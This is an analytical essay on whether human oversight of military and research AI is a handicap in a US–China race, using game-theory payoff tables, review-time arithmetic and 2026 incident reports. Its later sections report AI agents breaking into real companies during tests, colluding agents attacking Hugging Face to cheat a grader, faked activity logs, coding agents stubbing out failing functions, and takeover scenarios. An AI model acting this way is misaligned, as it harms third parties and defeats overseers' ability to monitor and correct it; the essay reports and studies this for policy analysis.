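Hill and Gerras give three reasons to expect that America's adversaries will build autonomous weapons. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, so they can use machines to make up for a shortage of soldiers. Authoritarian rulers also fear coups, and an army of machines is less likely to turn on them. Finally, both governments fear the United States.

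The first two reasons would remain even if the United States gave up such weapons, and if they are strong enough, Russia and China will build the weapons anyway. Fear of the United States is different because American restraint might reduce it. Hill and Gerras write that "simple game theory" suggests Russia and China will feel compelled to develop these weapons in case the Americans get ahead. A state that accelerates only for that reason is behaving as it would in an assurance game.

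In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible restrictions but didn't want to limit themselves in comparison with their adversaries. Only 35 countries signed the summit's 20 non-binding principles, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number of signatories later rose to 40, RSIS (2026) reports, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document.

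In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, an analyst named Jin offers a similar explanation for the two refusals. Rules on military AI are very hard to verify because the systems are secret, so each state worries that its adversaries will sign and then cheat. Jin calls this "a classic prisoner's dilemma". Jin's explanation and the Dutch minister's remark establish that P is above S, but not that T is above R, because neither shows that a government would want to cheat on a rival it knew to be complying. The refusals are weak evidence for either ranking, since delegates at the summit also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe for some countries' reluctance to sign.

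In November 2026 the US government said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. A promise without a method is easy to make, and this one doesn't cover AI research. Still, it makes the third premise harder to state as fact. Some analysts already reject the view that the two states are bound to race. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries.

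### Subordination and loss of control

The fourth premise matters because it determines how much danger a state should accept to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 1 to A, while coming second and losing control are each worth 0. If both states keep their approvers, neither loses control and A has an even chance of coming first, so R is 0.5. If only A drops its approvers, it loses control with probability *q*. Otherwise, its chance of coming first rises to 0.75. T is then 0.75(1 − *q*), which exceeds R if *q* is below one third. A government that considers losing control and coming second equally bad could therefore rationally accept a 30 per cent risk of losing control, even if its rival kept its approvers.

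If losing control is instead ten times as far below victory as coming second is, and nothing else changes, it is worth −9. T is then 0.75(1 − *q*) − 9*q*, which is above R only if *q* is below about 2.6 per cent.

Subordination comes closest to being as bad as extinction if it would be permanent. Conquered peoples have usually been able to hope that the regime would weaken or fall. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could end that hope. A dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising, and AI could assess every citizen for signs of dissent. If he is right, the survivors of a defeat could not count on recovering from it, and the chance of recovery is the usual reason for considering defeat less bad than extinction.

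They would still be alive, though, and most people would probably think that important. A government's leaders may rank the outcomes differently, because they would lose power in either case and might lose their lives. Their judgment about the national interest could partly reflect their own position.

The comparison also depends on the kind of loss of control. A limited failure that people could reverse after a year would be better than permanent subjection to a rival, but human extinction would be worse. So the fourth premise is most plausible when the loss of control is mild and the rival's rule would be harsh and permanent.

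Even then, the argument depends on the rival keeping control of its own AI. If B reaches superintelligence first because it removed its human approvers, it may be unable to dominate anyone, and A would face B's runaway system instead of B's government. Winning might not protect A's citizens from dictatorship either. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States.

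A Lowy Institute commentary describes an extreme case, a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but each fears the other's success more. It concludes that the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction, because the whole world shares that risk but only the winner gets the prize.

The argument that oversight is a handicap would hold if the risk of catastrophe were the same whatever a state did. If a rival's systems were certain to cause a catastrophe, a state would lose nothing by racing. But if the state's own acceleration raises the chance of catastrophe, it has to count that increase as a reason against racing, however many other countries would also suffer.

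### A lead that buys time

Aschenbrenner's argument from the danger of losing control of AI is better than the one about domination. He expects extreme safety risks during an intelligence explosion, and says the United States might need to stop for six months at a critical moment, or shift much of its computing power to research on preventing misalignment. A country two months ahead of its rival could not do that without risking being overtaken, but one two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead. Once American victory was certain, he would have Washington offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation.

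On this view, A should accelerate now so that it is in a position to exercise restraint later. This is a serious challenge to the shared-interest view because the people who make it agree that oversight is valuable and disagree only about how to get it.

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty the less realistic route because of how much a signatory could gain by cheating. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so a secret crash programme to build a few more would not have overturned the balance. It might have if each side had kept very few. He thinks an agreement on AI would resemble the second situation, because a secret head start of a few months could be decisive. His objection is weaker if a head start of that length would bring little advantage.

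The plan also works for only one state at a time. If A and B both accelerate to gain time for caution, neither may gain any, and both will have raced with fewer checks on their systems. B cannot know that A intends to slow down later, and even if it did, it would have little reason to be reassured, because A would decide the terms. A state that drops human approval to build its lead also takes on the added risk before it has a lead that would let it slow down.

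The United States' lead may also be too small for Aschenbrenner's six-month pause. If the lead were seven months, the pause would use up nearly all of it.

It is also uncertain whether a government with a lead would use it to improve safety. Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a precedent, describing it as the United States using its lead to enforce safety norms. The history is less encouraging. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and its proposal for international control of atomic energy failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, when five states had the bomb.

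Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government would act as the plan requires. They write that the Trump administration says it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether ASI would be properly aligned. It has also allowed sales of some advanced Nvidia chips to China, which seems inconsistent with protecting a lead. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews the 2024 essays and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls are among the developments that differed from what Aschenbrenner expected.

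The AI companies provide some evidence on the other side. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic and OpenAI paused training on new models in 2026 and largely restarted once they had strengthened their internal safeguards. So a leading developer will sometimes give up time to fix a particular problem. Neither company adopted a formal pause to slow development in general. Anthropic instead asked for a verifiable mechanism for "coordinated pacing" across the industry, and OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote about coordinating to slow down. If we take them at their word, these companies would spend more time on caution if their rivals did the same, but are reluctant to give up their lead by doing it alone.

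## How much speed human oversight costs

The first premise of the handicap argument is that human oversight slows a state down. This is trivially true, because any check takes some time. But A needs to know how long the check takes compared with the rest of the task, and how much time A would lose to mistakes without it.

### Why review costs more as AI gets faster

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the delay. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up part of a computation speeds up the whole only to a limited extent, because the rest takes as long as before. If a share *p* of a task becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

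Suppose a research task in A's laboratory takes 100 hours, including 10 hours of human review. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 20 times faster, that work takes 4.5 hours. With review, the task then takes 14.5 hours, which is about 6.9 times faster than before. As long as review takes 10 hours, faster AI can never make the whole task more than 10 times faster.

State B, which has dismissed its reviewers, finishes the same task in 4.5 hours. State A took 11 per cent longer than B before the speed-up and now takes more than three times as long, although its reviewers work as fast as before.

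| Speed-up of the AI's part | Hours of AI work | Hours of review | A's total | A's time as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 5 times | 18 | 10 | 28 | 1.6 |
| 20 times | 4.5 | 10 | 14.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

This is the best case for the handicap view, because it assumes that every task waits for a full review and that A can't reorganise the work. If ten reviewers could split the ten hours evenly, review would take one hour and the whole task would take 5.5 hours. A could also let its AI systems work on other tasks while they wait for review. That would raise A's total output, but it wouldn't speed up a chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last.

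### Weapons

In missile defence, a human decision can take up much of the time available. Suppose a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. The crew has about 67 seconds before it hits. If an officer needs 10 seconds to approve each interception, they can approve at most six, but an enemy can fire twenty missiles. An attacker using a drone swarm has the same problem. An operator who spent 10 seconds approving a target for each of 50 drones would need more than eight minutes.

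A crew can avoid the delay by authorising the defence in advance and stopping it if it goes wrong, an arrangement the Pentagon calls operator-supervised. The crew keeps some control but no longer judges each target.

In planned strikes, by contrast, staff may choose the target hours or days ahead, so a minute's delay for approval makes almost no difference. A nuclear power whose forces can survive an attack also doesn't need to decide instantly whether to retaliate. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a government with submarines at sea can wait until after it lands. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a stronger reason to hurry, but it could also address that fear by protecting them.

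Newer drones in the war in Ukraine are less vulnerable to jamming because they can guide themselves over the last stretch once they have locked on to a target. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine.

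These rates come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with drone manufacturers, who have products to sell. But the gain is so large that there would still be one even if the rates were considerably exaggerated.

Ukraine achieved almost all of this gain without giving up human decisions to attack. CSIS found that people still made those decisions, while software took over the steering. In combat the drones recognised targets from about a kilometre away on average, so a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour would steer itself for about 36 seconds. Even in the first assault without infantry, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered dozens of ground vehicles and drones by remote control.

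Relying on an operator is still a disadvantage when jamming cuts the radio link before the drone has locked on. A drone that could find its own targets could carry on. When CSIS did its study, though, the main obstacle to such drones was that the AI wasn't good enough, and swarms existed only in small experiments. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* adds that Ukraine's self-guiding drones could not yet hit moving trucks. It also quotes the former commander-in-chief Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who expected autonomous weapons to transform the battlefield by 2027. If Zaluzhnyi is right about swarms, having only one operator for 50 drones will soon matter much more than it did in 2024.

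### AI agents

People may keep the formal power to approve an AI agent's actions but hardly use it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action by default. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, they rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

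A 97 per cent approval rate does not show how well people catch dangerous requests, because nearly all the requests could have been safe. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated classifier that examines each action blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

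The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have let through. Adding their approval to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Real users might be more careful, since the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests tire people, but points out that the classifier still misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

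Among business customers who adopted the automated check, its users deliver about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). The most productive teams may have been the first to switch. If the check accounted for the whole difference, approving every action would reduce a team's output by a fifth, which is a large loss for catching about one dangerous command in seven.

Although an automated check can't replace human oversight, a state could use one for routine actions so that its people can focus on reviewing plans. Claude Code's users seem to read plans more carefully than routine actions.

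As users gain experience with an AI agent, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.)

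In the same study, humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. People therefore supervised less closely on the tasks where mistakes were probably harder to spot.

Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible. If A required approval for those alone, its people would review eight actions in every thousand. But Claude itself classified the actions for this estimate, and someone has to recognise an irreversible action before it happens. That may be harder in AI research than in ordinary programming. A laboratory can delete a badly trained model, but only if its staff realise that something is wrong with it.

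### One engineer and 64 agents

One person can supervise a large amount of work by AI agents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the engineer Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Claude agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into Rust. The agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with about 64 working at once at the peak. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

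Sumner can't have read all the resulting code. The change added just over a million lines, and reading one line every second, day and night, would have taken longer than the whole project. Sumner read samples of the code and mostly watched how the agents worked.

About two minutes into the main translation, the agents began interfering with each other's work by using commands that set aside or discard changes. Sumner had those commands banned. Later, when the task was to get the code to compile, the agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile. Sumner changed the instructions, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

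Other agents did the detailed checking. At least two reviewed each coding agent's work for faults, and they found memory errors in code that had compiled successfully. Before accepting the new version, Sumner confirmed that Bun's suite of some 60,000 tests had actually run and that all of them had passed.

Even so, at least 19 faults got through, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step ran in the debugging version but not in the release version.

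Supervision this thin can catch bad working methods, and tests can catch the failures someone thought to test for. Bun was a favourable case for both, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests already existed. A's laboratory has no correct earlier version to compare a new AI model with, and a model with a slightly wrong goal might pass every test of its abilities.

### AI research

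OpenAI's pauses in 2026 let us measure the delay from restraint in days. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the company's current safeguards.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news report in 日本時事新聞, gives the timetable. Automated monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to check it three minutes later, and the run stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then spent 11 days finding the cause and adding two independent barriers. Nearly all of the delay therefore came from investigation and repair, so faster human reactions would barely have shortened it. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

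In August the company had disclosed an earlier two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models it meant to release. The two pauses total about 25 days, roughly an eighth of the seven-month American lead that Mahmood mentioned. That figure overstates the loss because other work continued, but it also leaves out further delays. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time.

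OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

Such delays will probably recur. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that became the rule, review would add some time to every such run.

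Monitoring uses computing power as well as time. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored models use. With a fixed supply, a laboratory that monitored everything would have about a sixth less computing power for the work itself. Unlike the ten hours of human review in the table, this overhead grows only in proportion to the work, so it would never make A twelve times slower than B.

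People step in when the monitors raise an alarm. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. This slows work much less than approving every action, but it works only if the monitors notice the problem. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has found such reasoning an unreliable guide to a model's motives.

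OpenAI's figures leave out the delay that matters most under A's rule, the time experiments spend waiting for a researcher's approval. How far this delay slows A relative to B depends heavily on how much of the research consists of computing. Suppose that 50 of the 100 hours in the earlier example are computing time that nobody can shorten, and that AI does another 40 hours' work 20 times faster. A then needs 62 hours, including 10 hours of review, while B needs 52 hours without review. A takes 19 per cent longer than B, instead of more than three times as long. If AI systems found ways to do the same experiments with much less computing, the proportional gap would widen again.

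### When review saves time

Review saves time when it catches a mistake that would have taken longer to fix than the review took. In an example from Anthropic's own research, an agent tried to shut down processes across a large computing cluster and delete running jobs. It would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors if an automated check hadn't stopped it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a model built for long tasks, under limited conditions, saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to design better tests.

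The size of the saving depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose that a serious fault, if nobody notices it at first, eventually forces a halt of 11 days, or 264 hours, like OpenAI's. If reviewers catch every such fault, 10 hours of review per task save time on average when more than about 4 per cent of tasks contain one. If they catch half, the threshold is 8 per cent. If they catch only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, it rises to 28 per cent.

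A laboratory is very unlikely to have faults that serious in more than a quarter of its tasks, so reviewers who approve things by reflex almost certainly take up more of A's time than they save. Careful reviewers could still save time overall if they concentrated on the few tasks most likely to go badly wrong. So the handicap view that all human oversight is a delay is right about some kinds of review and probably wrong about others.

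OpenAI chose to pause in September when it could have carried on, so the delay came from restraint. It also came from a mistake, because a better barrier would have kept the model off the internet. A less cautious rival would have skipped the pause and gained 11 days, provided that the unfixed fault did no damage.

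## The argument that losing control harms the state that deploys the AI

A state can accept that human oversight costs time and still want to keep it, because the accidents that oversight prevents would hurt the state itself. This argument has three premises:

1. Dropping human oversight makes a state more likely to lose control of its AI.
2. At least part of the resulting harm falls on the state that deployed the AI.
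3. The added risk of that harm outweighs the gain from speed.

If all three premises are true, State A does better to keep its approvers whenever it expects State B to keep its own, so R is above T in the payoff table. The premises leave open whether P is above S, which the handicap argument is meant to show. One can therefore accept both arguments without contradiction, and together they describe an assurance game.

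### Early statements by Danzig and Grace

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, set out much of this argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. Danzig accepted that the American military had good reasons to seek technological superiority, but denied that superiority was the same as security. Strong forces deter attacks but don't prevent accidents. Other countries also tend to copy new technologies soon after they are invented, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety, and the effects of their accidents can spread. Danzig expected the American national security establishment to lose control of its own creations a number of times. The report therefore urged the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own technologies.

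Danzig's report is difficult to cite in support of A's approvers, though, because it found that keeping humans in the loop was "of little and declining benefit". According to Breaking Defense's *Why a human in the loop can't control AI* (2018), it is probably too late by the time a decision reaches the operator, so Danzig wanted designers to build in safeguards from the start. This doubt about the first premise applies mainly to last-minute approval, and much less to people who study a system before deployment or can shut it down afterwards.

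Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, modeled the argument as three simple games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In each game, two players own goods worth 10 each and can build AI at a cost of 1. In the "arms race", a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. In the "suicide race", both players lose everything if either builds. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building leads to disaster half the time and to the arms race otherwise, so the payoffs are the average of those in the first two games.

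| Grace's game | R | T | P | S | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 | build, whatever the other does |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −11 | −10 | hold back, whatever the other does |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 | do what the other does |

In the terms used earlier, these are a prisoner's dilemma, harmony and an assurance game, and they differ only in the chance of disaster. Grace invented the numbers and thought the real situation was too complicated for such a small model, but the examples still show that a race with a large prize need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

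In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace added that someone can always win a classic arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race might be the AI. The essay compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because a clumsier person might sprint. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that a state with a decisive advantage might put itself at the top of a global hierarchy, but if its superintelligence escaped control, the AI might take that place instead.

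### Superintelligence as a danger to its owner

In *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions made by advocates of a race to superintelligence (ASI) count against racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, that ASI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival.

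The argument treats the severity of losing control separately from its likelihood. The severity follows almost directly from the assumption that an AI system could overwhelm the armed forces of every great power, because those would include the forces of the state that built it.

The argument that a state would be likely to lose control of its AI rests on the sudden leap in capability that a decisive advantage would require. Methods of control that worked before the leap might fail after it, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. A race would make this worse by drawing people and money away from research on control.

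Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is. They don't need to, because opponents who dismiss the danger by saying that ASI would be less powerful than feared also weaken the case for racing to build it.

The atomic bomb gave the United States an enormous advantage in 1945 without any danger that the bomb would form its own plans. ASI could act by itself, and Katzke and Futerman think autonomous action is a key part of its military value. But a state might get much of the military benefit with less of the danger by using a closely confined ASI to design interceptors and submarine sensors that people would build and operate. People would still have to check designs they might not understand. Confinement of this kind is also a form of oversight, so this option doesn't support dropping oversight to go faster.

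Their critique includes two other dangers. One is war, which could start if a nuclear-armed rival attacked the project's data centres and chip factories. Secrecy wouldn't solve this, because the rival would keep pace if its spies got in and would have more reason to attack if they didn't. The other is a coup, which would be far more likely to succeed because the few people in charge of an obedient ASI would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country.

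A's approval rule would do little about either of these dangers, because the approvers might work for the people planning the coup. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore makes a stronger case for not building ASI at all than for building it under supervision.

### The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, or assurance game, but their payoff table doesn't seem to fit this. It gives each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, a state that cooperates alone gets 2 and one that defects alone gets 0. Each state would then do better by cooperating whatever its rival did, since 10 is more than 0 and 2 is more than 1. This would make it a harmony game, in which cooperation doesn't depend on trust.

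Their text describes a different game, in which each state should defect if the other does. The most likely explanation is that the payoffs for the two mixed outcomes are in reverse order. If the lone defector gets 2 and the lone cooperator gets 0, then R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, which matches the game they describe.

With those corrected numbers, A should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that B will. This fits their claim that cooperation is possible even if verification is far from perfect. But the threshold is low partly because cooperating alone is only slightly worse than mutual defection, and elsewhere they treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case outcome for a state. If S, the payoff for cooperating alone, were −80 and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to 91 per cent. A great danger from racing makes cooperation attractive,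 but it doesn't by itself make a state willing to risk cooperating alone.

### A 10 per cent risk against a 20 per cent risk

Katzke and Futerman also give an example that seems to weaken their own argument. Suppose the United States is about to develop ASI and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop ASI, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, two outcomes the United States considers equally bad. It therefore develops ASI, because a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20 per cent chance.

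Katzke and Futerman want an argument that works on a government that cares only about its own survival. One could also object that a state has no right to gamble with everyone's lives, but a government that accepted this would not need persuading. The physicist Arthur Compton raised this objection when physicists feared that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that risk.

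Such a government should consider whether its own choice affects the 20 per cent figure, which the example treats as fixed. China may be considering ASI partly because the United States is. Suppose that a visible American commitment to hold back, on condition that China did the same, would lower the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5 per cent. The United States would then face a 5 per cent risk if it held back and a 10 per cent risk if it built, so it should hold back. The same is true whenever American restraint would bring the Chinese figure below 10 per cent. If China couldn't observe the restraint, or would build anyway, the figure would stay near 20 per cent and the United States should still build.

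The example also assumes that building removes the danger from China. That is reasonable for a state close to success, but less so for one in the middle of a race. Suppose China has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding first even if the United States tries to build. The total risk from building is then 15 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 85 per cent, or 23.5 per cent. The United States would do better to hold back, even if its restraint had no effect on China.

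The two risks in the example are also assumed to be equally bad. If the 20 per cent were entirely the risk of Chinese dominance, and losing control were more than twice as bad, the United States should hold back with the original numbers.

### Accidents among a state's own forces

Real accidents with automated systems have so far been much smaller than the ones in these examples. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS 2017), killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery also targeted an American F-16 by mistake, and the F-16 fired on the battery's radar.

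A Royal Air Force investigation found that an undetected fault in the Tornado's identification equipment was a major factor in the loss of the plane, FlightGlobal reported. But the investigators also found serious shortcomings in how the Patriot battery operated. Parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was working alone when it misclassified the plane.

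The victims belonged to the state that deployed the system and to its ally, which is consistent with the second premise. But the army still had control in the sense used here, because it could switch the Patriots off or change how it used them. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Pentagon advisory task force called the system a "substantial success", and it appears to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. A government may well accept accidents of this size to keep a useful weapon, so the Patriot case doesn't support the third premise.

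### Models that attacked real companies in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI models that were asked to attack practice targets in security tests broke into real companies' systems without being told to.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three AI models broke into real companies' systems during testing. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, the most serious harm Anthropic identified in that report. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, then used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Neither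 of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed anything.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. In July it had considered the first three closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. In September it changed its assessment. It now thought the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did or had pursued any goal beyond the task.

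OpenAI's incident in July was larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most joined because they hoped to learn how to cheat an automated marker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that credentials on four other platforms were also compromised.

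OpenAI was also a victim. Its agents caused an outage of an internal service and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, and the company delayed its most advanced training runs. The incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which by then had contacted the FBI.

These events are fairly good evidence for the first premise. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it had improved those monitors with hindsight. On the other hand, an OpenAI team had already noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July didn't know how significant these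 signs were. Having staff watch the systems isn't enough, because people can see a warning and still fail to act on it.

The second premise also gets some support, since much of the known harm from OpenAI's agents fell on OpenAI and on another company headquartered in the United States. The third gets very little, because there were no reported deaths and people regained control. A government that expected nothing worse than this might reasonably decide that speed was worth the risk.

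### From break-ins to catastrophe

The 2026 incidents show that an AI system can do harm without a hostile aim. OpenAI's agents attacked a company over a test score, and some continued after noting that their actions were probably unauthorised. But a catastrophe would require agents that could do much more damage and prevent people from stopping them. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do worse things in other circumstances.

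We also cannot tell from the incidents how often such things will happen. Anthropic found only four in a search of about 481 million transcripts, but the model probably had no similar opportunity in most of them. When Anthropic simulated part of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. So the behaviour may be common when the opportunity arises, though models may act differently in a simulation than in the real world.

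Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident feels more than halfway from the simple cheating models were known for six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In August, Cotra expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep an unauthorised operation running secretly inside an AI company. They might then gradually gain control of the company's research and its future models.

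Cotra is right that the change in scale was large. But a takeover of this kind would require agents to deceive people for months, and the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to deceive the automated marker. That difference may be smaller than it seems, because some agents faked parts of their activity records, which human investigators also rely on. The incidents make a temporary loss of control much more plausible, but the case for a permanent one still depends mostly on arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

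### If the risk is small

Even a small chance of catastrophe matters if the catastrophe is bad enough. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, even a 1 per cent risk is enough to make an agreement to hold back stable. One reader objected that winning might be as good as disaster is bad, since a winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own ends. The reader also doubted that real decision-makers think in such terms.

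Whether A should keep its approval rule depends less on the total risk of losing control than on how much of that risk the approvers remove. Suppose A has a 10 per cent chance of losing control without approvers, and dropping them raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. If the approvers would prevent half of the disasters, A should keep them as long as the drop from second place to losing control is more than four times as large as the drop from first place to second. If they would prevent only 13.6 per cent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it would have to be about 16 times as large. Someone who thinks human approval is mostly a formality can therefore take the danger of AI very seriously and still see little reason to wait for approval.

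### If the state bears only part of the harm

A state that gains all the benefit of speed may suffer only part of the harm from an accident. If its AI agents disrupt banks around the world, most of those banks will be in other countries. A government that cares only about its own citizens will ignore the damage abroad.

This can change the game even when the total harm stays the same. As before, suppose a lead is worth 3 and falling behind is worth −5. Each state that drops its approvers also causes accidents with an expected harm of 8, split between the two states in some proportion. R is always 0.

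| Share of the harm that falls on the state that caused it | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −5 | −8 | −5 | harmony |
| Half | −1 | −8 | −9 | assurance game |
| A quarter | 1 | −8 | −11 | prisoner's dilemma |

If both states drop the rule, each loses 8 in every case. But when three quarters of the harm falls on the other state, each still gains by dropping it. For such harms, the states would need both trust and a penalty, such as having to pay for the damage they cause abroad.

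The objection is much weaker when the harm is extinction, because A would lose everything even though other states would share the harm. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who points out that a threat to all of humanity also threatens each nation's survival.

The people who make the decision may have different stakes from their country, though. In the Time essay, Grace notes that most of us may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a great deal. The same could be true of a president who hopes to be remembered for winning, or of an elderly ruler who expects superintelligence to cure ageing and may not live to see it if development is slow. Leaders might then face a prisoner's dilemma even if their nation faces an assurance game.

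### If one careless state can undo everyone's care

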